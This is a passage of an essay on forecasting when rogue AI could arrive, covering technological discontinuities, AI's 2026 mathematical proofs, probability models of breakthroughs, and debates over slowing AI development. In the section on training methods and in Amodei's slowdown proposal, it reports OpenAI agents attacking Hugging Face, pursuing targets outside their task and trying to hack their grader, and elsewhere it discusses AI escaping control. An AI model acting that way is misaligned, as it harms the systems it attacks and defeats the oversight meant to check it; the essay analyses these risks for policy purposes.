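A better test is to count sudden jumps across many technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for them in 38 technological trends, from building heights to the speed of transatlantic messages. For each trend, AI Impacts extended the past rate of progress and calculated how many years early each new record came. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5 years, so it came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump "large" if it is at least 100 years, and "robust" if the new record is clearly outside any plausible continuation of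 the old trend.

| Development | Measure | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the ocean | 351 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |
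| Penicillin | US deaths from syphilis | Under 10 years |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition network, 2012 | Share of images labelled wrongly | Under 10 years |
| Chess programs, 1984 to 2018 | Rating of the best program | Under 10 years |

Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump, and ten events caused all of these jumps. The 32% figure overstates how common such jumps are, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies and gives a rough guess that a third of those, or about 8% of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

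These counts are hard to turn into a forecast for AI. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump per year, which gives about 2% over twenty years. But about 1.4% of new records were such jumps, and at that rate a field that sets a record every month would have a 97% chance of at least one in twenty years. Neither estimate is much use, because the yearly rate includes long stretches of ancient history, and the per-record rate assumes that a monthly benchmark record is as likely to be a large jump as the first telegraph cable was.

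Measuring jumps in years also works badly for something growing as fast as AI. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, ten years of progress would lengthen time horizons about ten-billion-fold, so hardly anything could count as even a moderate jump. One year of progress arriving overnight would lengthen them tenfold, which might be enough to take an AI beyond human control, but AI Impacts would not count it. Under its rules, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress at once isn't a jump either, although most people would call that a breakthrough (AI Impacts, 2019).

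Steady progress can produce a sudden jump in a record. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first non-stop Atlantic flight. The Wrights' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged a few years later. Aeroplanes then got steadily faster, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so. When one could, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone following the range and speed of aircraft could have seen this jump coming, though it would have astonished anyone who followed only the crossing record.

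Progress also tends to speed up after a jump. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a forecaster who has just been surprised should expect more surprises soon.

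### From 2054 to 2026

The clearest recent surprise came in mathematics. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or help substantially, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027.

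AI's results in mathematics in 2025 gave little reason to expect bigger advances. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other 8. An expert might have made any one of these improvements in a few months.

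In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture in geometry. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, showing that the equations for a moving fluid can break down, with some point of a smooth flow speeding up without limit. On 6 October the company released 706 more results, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

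Forecasters did not expect the Riemann proof, even after Navier-Stokes. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the Metaculus forecast was still about 2035 just before the proof, and that Terence Tao had said "maybe 2050" 35 days before it. Tao gave that date even though he had told Live Science (*AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*) in December 2025 that AI would solve thousands of conjectures within a few years, including a few high-profile ones.

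This is very close to the Wright case, and it wasn't chosen in hindsight, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test of AI and recorded their forecasts. A few of those forecasts were right. In December 2024, one person bet at even odds that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won $200.

Inside knowledge would have helped predict the proof, but only shortly before it came. In August Anthropic had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Claude failed, but it raised the share of those zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a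 proof, which was a fair reading of the August result. Alpöge's own timeline of the advances that led to the proof begins on 6 October, so even he may not have seen the route more than about six weeks ahead.

### A new idea or an unseen threshold?

The Navier-Stokes solution looks like the last step in an approach that people had already developed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who between 2021 and 2023 found a way to stack infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the combination breaks down. Their method needed an outside force too irregular for the prize rules. OpenAI's agents found a version with a smooth force.

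About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, which cost several million dollars. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began only on 1 September and used an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI started because of a rumour, which wasn't quite true, that Alpöge and a colleague had already solved a Millennium problem. Without the rumour, the same model might have produced the result months later. The date of a breakthrough can depend on when somebody decides to spend the money, as Szilard had found.

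The Riemann proof may be more original. In the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker statement used many ideas that people had "toyed with". At first glance, he thought the full proof had completely different ingredients. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much was new theory and how much was existing technique. The computer-checked version runs to 17 million lines, so finding out could take years. Alpöge says he found a way to combine two ideas, one of them itself new, in a simplified setting, and that Claude then went far beyond him in applying them to the real problem.

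But a new idea in mathematics doesn't have to come from a new idea in AI. For the timing of rogue AI, it matters more whether the systems improved through some unexpected invention or just kept getting better until they were good enough. Steady improvement can look sudden from outside, as it probably did with AlphaGo. Suppose a proof takes 40 steps, and the AI has to get every one of them right:

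| Errors per step | Chance of a complete proof |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 2.5% | 36% |
| 1.25% | 60% |

The error rate halves with each row, so progress is steady. Someone who saw only whether the AI had produced a proof would see no progress for a long time and then a breakthrough. The numbers are only illustrative, because real systems can check their work and try again, but the pattern is the same as with aircraft that couldn't quite cross the ocean.

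I think this explains most of what happened in 2026. FrontierMath scores more than doubled in about nine months, and models solved harder problems over the summer and autumn. Todd had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights, but it turned out to be narrow. The explanation isn't certain, because the best results came from unreleased models, and the companies say little about how they trained them. They may have used a new method that outsiders haven't heard about.

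Forecasters can also overreact to a surprise. In the week after the Riemann proof, a prediction market's odds that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks the earlier odds were too low but calls the increase an overreaction.

### If breakthroughs arrive at random

Suppose, though, that dangerous AI does need new ideas. A simple model treats each breakthrough as a random event that is equally likely to come in any year, however long people have waited. Researchers need n of them, one after another, and each takes m years on average. The chance of having all of them within t years is:

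P = 1 − e^(−t/m) × [1 + t/m + (t/m)²/2! + … + (t/m)^(n−1)/(n−1)!]

The part after the minus sign is the chance of getting fewer than n breakthroughs in the time available. For example, if three are needed and each takes 10 years on average, 20 years should bring an average of two. The chances of getting none, one and two are 13.5%, 27% and 27%, which add up to about 68%. That leaves a 32% chance of at least three.

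| Breakthroughs needed | 10 years each | 30 years each |
|---|---|---|
| One | 86% | 49% |
| Three | 32% | 3% |

In this model, breakthroughs come without warning. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even when the next roll will be the 1. Likewise, if one missing breakthrough takes 30 years on average, an honest expert will say "about thirty years" every year until it happens. Wilbur Wright's reasoning could therefore have been sound in 1901, when he said that people would not fly for fifty years, even though he and his brother flew two years later.

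The model also shows that a long wait is only weak evidence that AI is impossible. A 2011 discussion, *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, considered someone who was 90% sure in 2000 that AI was possible and expected it to take 50 years on average. After thirty years without AI, she should still be 83% sure that it is possible if it needs one breakthrough, or 88% sure if it needs five. The failures of the Dartmouth group and of Simon are therefore a poor reason to think that AGI will never come.

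Nobody knows what numbers to put into the formula. To count the missing breakthroughs, someone would have to know what a finished system looks like, and the sceptics who list missing pieces don't agree on the list. The number might be zero, in which case present methods are enough and the date depends on when steady progress reaches the threshold.

The rate is just as uncertain. Someone might count three breakthroughs in AI since 2012, or roughly one every five years: AlexNet, the "transformer" design behind language models in 2017, and models that reason at length in 2024. But with only three events, if they came at random, the true average gap could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 23 years. If AI needs three more, the chance of getting them within twenty years is then anywhere from 6% to almost 100%. Disagreement about which past advances to count adds further uncertainty. By AI Impacts'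 measure, for example, AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend.

These figures also depend on the assumption that breakthroughs come one after another. If researchers can work on all three at the same time, the 32% rises to 65% and the 3% rises to 12%.

The rate of breakthroughs is also unlikely to stay constant. If AI made researchers find new ideas twice as fast, the average wait for each breakthrough would fall from 10 years to 5, and the chance of three within twenty years would rise from 32% to 76%. If the average wait started at 30 years instead, the chance would rise from 3% to 15%. After AI's results in mathematics in 2026, it seems reasonable to expect at least some speed-up, though a proof is easier to check than an idea for building better AI.

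## Can rogue AI within twenty years be ruled out, and what follows if it cannot?

If dangerous AI still needs new ideas, those ideas might come next year or in the 2060s. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this uncertainty as a reason to act now, though some people treat it as a reason not to worry yet. The online material for *If Anyone Builds It* argues that people may never learn the date while there is still time to act.

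Their reasoning also supports the claim that nobody can rule out rogue AI by the end of 2046. With that limit added, the argument is:

1. Not knowing when an event will come is no evidence that it is far off.
2. To rule out an event within twenty years, someone needs a proof that it is impossible, or a known obstacle that will take more than twenty years to clear.
3. For rogue AI, nobody has either.
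4. So nobody can rule out rogue AI within twenty years.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Someone who has never seen the timetable has no reason to think the next bus is an hour away. The second sets a high standard, but it can be met. No astronaut will reach the nearest star by 2046, because it is over four light-years away and a ship leaving tomorrow would have to average a fifth of the speed of light. The fastest probe so far has reached less than a thousandth of the speed of light.

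### Looking for an obstacle

A lasting obstacle to any one of the four conditions (capability, disposition, opportunity and a failure to stop the system) would rule out rogue AI.

It seems unlikely that anyone will prove machines can't be capable enough, since brains are physical and already do most of what a rogue AI would need to do. A shortage of chips, power or data is a more plausible obstacle. METR found no serious bottleneck at Anthropic, but that finding covers only 12 months. Still, a shortage that might start in 2030 and might last until 2046 isn't a known obstacle.

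The economist David Friedman made a similar point in Cato Unbound in 2018. He was answering the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who had put AI with all the abilities of the human mind "somewhere between a century and infinity away". Friedman separated the computer from the program. He expected computers as powerful as a brain within a few decades, but nobody knew whether anyone could write the program, so it might come next week, next century or never. (He also thought human-level AI unlikely within a decade or two, which sits a little awkwardly with "next week".)

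A training method that reliably gave AI systems the goals their developers intended would make the second condition harder to meet, but nobody has such a method. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) how the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed and tried to hack the system grading them. Even a perfect method would only help if every developer used it.

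Governments could deny AI systems the opportunity to go rogue by keeping the most capable ones off the internet. But companies can change a system's permissions in an afternoon. Friedman also pointed out that a useful technology doesn't need to be accepted everywhere, so one country willing to let these systems online is enough to give them that opportunity.

The remaining possibility is that people prevent rogue AI. They may well succeed, but this is an odd reason to rule it out, because their success depends on continuing to take the danger seriously. A city that chlorinates its water can expect no cholera next year, but its engineers can't use that forecast as a reason to stop adding chlorine. An international agreement with inspections and a long record of compliance might be reliable enough to count as an obstacle, but no such agreement exists.

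### Vogons

The argument holds, then, but its conclusion is very weak. Nobody can rule out a supervolcano or an alien invasion by 2046 either. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that a fleet of Vogon warships (from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*) might be on its way to demolish the Earth, and that rapid progress in AI might be humanity's only hope. The reader asked, "Are you willing to take that chance?" while admitting that there was no evidence for or against the fleet.

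The joke works because the imaginary threat would be a reason to develop AI *faster*. If the mere possibility of a threat could justify a policy, it could also justify the opposite policy. Another reader complained of "null hypothesis football", in which one side assumes the risk is zero until proven otherwise and the other assumes the reverse.

"Cannot be ruled out" is compatible with a probability of one in two and with one in a billion. It is a fair answer to someone who says that rogue AI won't happen by 2046, but it doesn't help an official decide how much to spend on preventing it. An alien attack can't be ruled out either, but there is more evidence for the risk of rogue AI, because several companies are spending enormous sums on more capable AI and their agents have already broken into other people's systems.

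People also often rule things out without a proof or a known obstacle because the chance is too small to worry about, as passengers do when they board an aeroplane. A well-supported estimate of one in a million would therefore be enough to rule out rogue AI, whatever the second premise requires, but nobody has produced one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and got a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043, which is 4,000 times as high as one in a million, even though they used a very demanding definition.

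### Cowen and Alexander

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can make such estimates. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argued that people are bad at predicting the long-run effects of a radical technology. Nobody at the beginning of printing foresaw the scientific revolution or printing's role in Europe's religious wars. Cowen therefore recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, treating every specific scenario, including human extinction, as possible but pretty unlikely. He also warned that destruction is much easier to describe than a future in which everything fits together, so the longer people argue about the future, the more pessimistic they become.

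Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to conclude that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. As a counterexample, he says that if astronomers spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, nobody would find it reassuring that we didn't know what it would do.

He couldn't tell what the strongest version of Cowen's argument was, so he tried three. Cowen might mean that things almost never wipe out humanity, so AI probably won't. That depends on which things we count. Alexander reckons that there have been about a hundred major inventions since farming, none of which killed everyone, but also about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human-like species arose, and each time the older species disappeared. The first list suggests a risk of about 0% and the second about 100%. (It's doubtful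 that the newcomers caused all of those extinctions, but the inventions aren't a very good comparison either.)

Or Cowen might mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, which would give it a 1% chance. But then anyone could halve the estimated risk by thinking of another hundred outcomes. Finally, he might mean that people should treat a risk as zero until somebody proves it exists. Alexander compares this to the start of the Covid pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, though nobody had yet studied the question.

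This is a little unfair to Cowen, who never said that everything would be fine. He expected great upheaval and had helped to fund research on alignment. He argued for going ahead because the long period of calm was ending anyway, so turning AI down wouldn't preserve it. But he also expected the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, and it's hard to see how he could know that if nobody can foresee AI's effects.

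A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* pointed out that engineers can warn that a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society over a century. Asking whether an AI could escape its developers is more like asking about the reactor design, though nobody understands AI systems as well as engineers understand reactors.

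The essay *0. Introduction* defends Cowen's agnosticism, treating it as a real disagreement about method. If history is as complex and context-dependent as it looks to people who study it deeply, forecasters may overrate their ability to predict social change. That is a good reason to spread probability over many years and outcomes, but not to put all of it on late dates or good outcomes.

Alexander's own estimate was a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction. He also said that someone who knows nothing about a claim, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a 50% chance. This rule gives contradictory answers when applied to dates. It gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance of first arriving in the ten years after that, which together make arrival by 2046 certain. But it also gives arrival by 2046 a 50% chance.

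### From ignorance to a number

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 study for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. The only news this person received was a yearly note saying how much research and computing had gone into the field and that AGI didn't exist yet. Davidson asked what chance this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

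Davidson began with the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as a trial with some fixed but unknown chance of success. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (n + 2)

If we start by counting one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then after n years without AGI, the chance of it arriving in the next year is 1/(n + 2). By the beginning of 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI, so the chance for the next year was 1/66, or 1.5%. The chance over the next k years is k/(n + k + 1), which gives 16/81, or 20%, for the 16 years to 2036.

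This is the random-arrival model for a single breakthrough, except that the forecaster doesn't know the rate and lowers her estimate of it after every failure.

Unfortunately, the rule has the same flaw as Alexander's. Before any failures it gives 1/2, so the founders of AI should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten. Counting months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%. Davidson therefore replaced the 1/2 with a more sensible starting chance, 1/N. The chance of success in the next k years becomes

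k / (N + n + k − 1)

With N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

The figure of 300 is a judgement based on several comparisons, each of which suggests a different number. Davidson listed 11 ambitious technologies and scientific goals that researchers eventually reached, in a median of 75 years. That list suggests a first-year chance of between 1 in 300 and 1 in 50, depending on how much he allowed for the failures it leaves out. Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare enough to suggest a chance of less than 1 in 130. Notable mathematical conjectures are solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, though Davidson thought this the least relevant comparison. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

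The starting date matters as well, because it determines how many years count as failures. Davidson mostly used 1956, but he also considered 1650, around when philosophers began trying to represent thought as a system of symbols, and 2000, around when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable. His formula gives the following chances of AGI in the twenty years from 2027 to 2046:

| Chance in the first year | Start in 1650 | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
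|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 5% | 22% | 42% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 11% | 14% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.9% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

Someone who starts out optimistic learns a lot from the failures, so the starting date makes a big difference in the top row. It makes hardly any difference in the bottom row, because that forecaster already expected seventy years without AGI.

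A trial can also be a fixed percentage increase in the total amount of AI research, rather than a year. The field is growing so fast that many such trials now fit into each year, which doubles Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Defining trials by increases in computing power instead raises it to 15%. Combining all three definitions, and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with anything from 1% to 18% seeming reasonable, and a 20% chance by 2100.

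Davidson's method uses almost no information about AI, yet the probability it gives for AGI by 2036 isn't tiny. He concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence against building it soon. In his framework, someone could put the probability much below 5% only if they had thought, before anyone tried to build AGI, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

Too much initial optimism about AGI can lower the final estimate of its probability. In the discussion of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, Davidson considered someone who gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses Laplace's rule. The rule gives such a high chance of early success that seventy years without AGI raise the probability that it is impossible from 20% to over 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 2%. If this person instead starts with a 1 in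 100 chance of AGI in the first year, the chance by 2036 is 6.3%.

### Adding the evidence

The semi-informative priors method has some use as a starting point, though one critic, commenting on Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), called it useless because AI research never had a clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability attached. The method does leave out a lot. The paper points out that it ignores how close today's systems are to AGI. In 2021 that made its near-term forecasts too high. Davidson said that anyone who could see that AGI wouldn't arrive before the end of 2028 should cut the 8% to about 4%.

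As of late 2026, most of the missing evidence favors a higher probability. The 5.1% in the table is equivalent to odds of 1 to 18.5. If everything AI has done since 2021, from day-long software projects to the Riemann proof, is ten times as likely in a world that gets AGI by 2046 as in one that doesn't, the odds become 10 to 18.5, or a 35% chance. The factor of ten is a guess, and many forecasters who study AI closely would choose a larger one.

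That figure covers only capability. The hypothetical forecaster who put the other three conditions at 40%, 50% and 30% would get about a 2% chance of rogue AI causing a loss of control by 2046. Her more worried colleague, at 80%, 90% and 60%, would get 15%. Neither number deserves much trust, but anyone who wants to rule the scenario out has to say which of the four factors is close to zero and why.

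### A year or a level of ability

Suppose a government orders every leading AI company to move its models onto hardened servers by 2030. If an AI able to steal its own code appears in 2028, the deadline is two years too late. If none appears before 2045, the companies will have paid for fifteen years of protection they didn't need.

The government could instead require the servers before any company trains a model that passes a particular test. The timing would then depend on the pace of progress, and nobody would have to agree on a forecast. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works partly this way, by tying safeguards to levels of ability.

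But safeguards take time to build. If the servers take a year to build and time horizons double every 3.6 months, models' horizons grow tenfold in that time, so the test has to trigger at a tenth of the dangerous level. If horizons double every seven months, it has to trigger at about a third. Nobody knows the dangerous level, so it is uncertain where to set the trigger, just as the date is uncertain.

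Somebody also has to notice when a model has reached that point. According to ETV Bharat, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with the company's internal data and found that the report "overall understates" how much progress was accelerating. Outsiders relying on the public report would have overestimated how much time they had.

Estimates of when rogue AI could arrive are still useful for deciding when to start preparing. Negotiating a treaty or training inspectors takes years, and that work has to begin before any test gives a warning. Expensive restrictions are better suited to being triggered by a test result.

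Mowshowitz argues that a plan has to work for both early and late arrival. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks it realistic, though unlikely, that people could lose control of the future that year. A plan is therefore bad if it needs more time than that, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. A safety group that spent its whole budget by the end of 2027 would have nothing left for 2032, and a government that had declared an emergency over nothing would find it harder to declare another. He also says he hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

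### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei proposed buying time, citing the recent acceleration in AI progress and the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in that attack could take over the entire internet by hijacking the computers connected to it, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei wants to "pace" development, which means giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. He doesn't want to stop training. The plan has three steps:

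- Companies give outside evaluators the access an employee would have. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) mentions desks, badges and company laptops.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. This might need waivers from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
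- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that this could include a "speed limit" on AI improving itself.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed him, but President Trump did not. Trump called the warnings a hoax and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia sided with Trump. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, suspected Anthropic of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. He said that if Anthropic's unreleased models were so frightening, it could slow down without anyone's permission.

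Others objected to parts of the plan or doubted that it would work. In Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026), Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block supported independent evaluations but not limits that the leading labs negotiate among themselves. George Kurtz of the security company CrowdStrike said it was too late for containment, because anyone can already download models capable of dangerous behaviour. The investor Gene Munster expected companies to slow down slightly at most, since each gains by racing while the others hold back.

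Munster's point also answers Sacks. A company that slows down alone mostly loses its place to a competitor, so permission to do so isn't worth much. Dorsey's objection is good, but it concerns who writes the rules, and having someone other than the leading labs write them could address it.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project go further, calling for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, or at least a substantial slowdown. They argue that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to design its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also think that if an American company built one soon, China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. If they're right, racing ahead wouldn't give the United States much of a lead. Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment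 and security are much better.

The urgency comes from the 2027 date, but most of the argument doesn't depend on it. A misaligned AI researcher would be just as dangerous in 2033. A later date would mainly leave more time to prepare for a pause, and perhaps to make one unnecessary.

### Resilience instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that limits on who may build powerful AI would be hard to enforce and would concentrate it in a few companies, where a single failure could affect everyone. They would rather make society resilient, meaning able to absorb harm and recover from it. Better software security, incident reporting and whistleblower protection are useful whether superintelligence is two years away or fifty, so people who disagree about the date can still agree on them.

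Resilience also answers Kurtz's point, since a slowdown at the leading companies doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded. But recovery requires people to still be in charge afterwards, so resilience helps much less against a permanent loss of control than against a bounded one, which people can eventually end. Replacing insecure software in hospitals and power companies also takes years, so Narayanan and Kapoor's programme would benefit from a slowdown even though they don't want to rely on one.

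### Too early or too late

Slowing AI development would delay its benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a one-year delay would lead to a great many deaths.

Acting too early can also waste the time gained. Amodei thinks the pause some people demanded in 2023 made little sense, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the failures that researchers need to study, so he believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. A pause in 2023 might still have given governments a head start on a treaty, because they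 can negotiate one without having a dangerous model to study.

Some rough arithmetic helps to compare the two mistakes. Suppose that a year's slowdown would remove a quarter of the risk of losing control. If the risk is 2%, the slowdown removes half a percentage point, so it is worthwhile if losing control would be at least 200 times as bad as a year's delay. If the risk is 15%, the ratio only has to be 27. Many people would accept either figure for a loss that was permanent, because a government can lift a slowdown it regrets but nobody could reverse the loss. (In practice, governments don't always lift restrictions they no longer need.)

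The assumption that a slowdown removes a quarter of the risk is at least as uncertain as the risk itself. If careful companies slow down and a careless one overtakes them, the slowdown could increase the risk, and a higher estimate of the risk would then strengthen the case against slowing down alone. If all the leading developers slow down together and use the time well, the slowdown could remove much more than a quarter of the risk. Whether they can do that depends on verification and on relations between the United States and China, and a better forecast of AGI wouldn't resolve the uncertainty about either.
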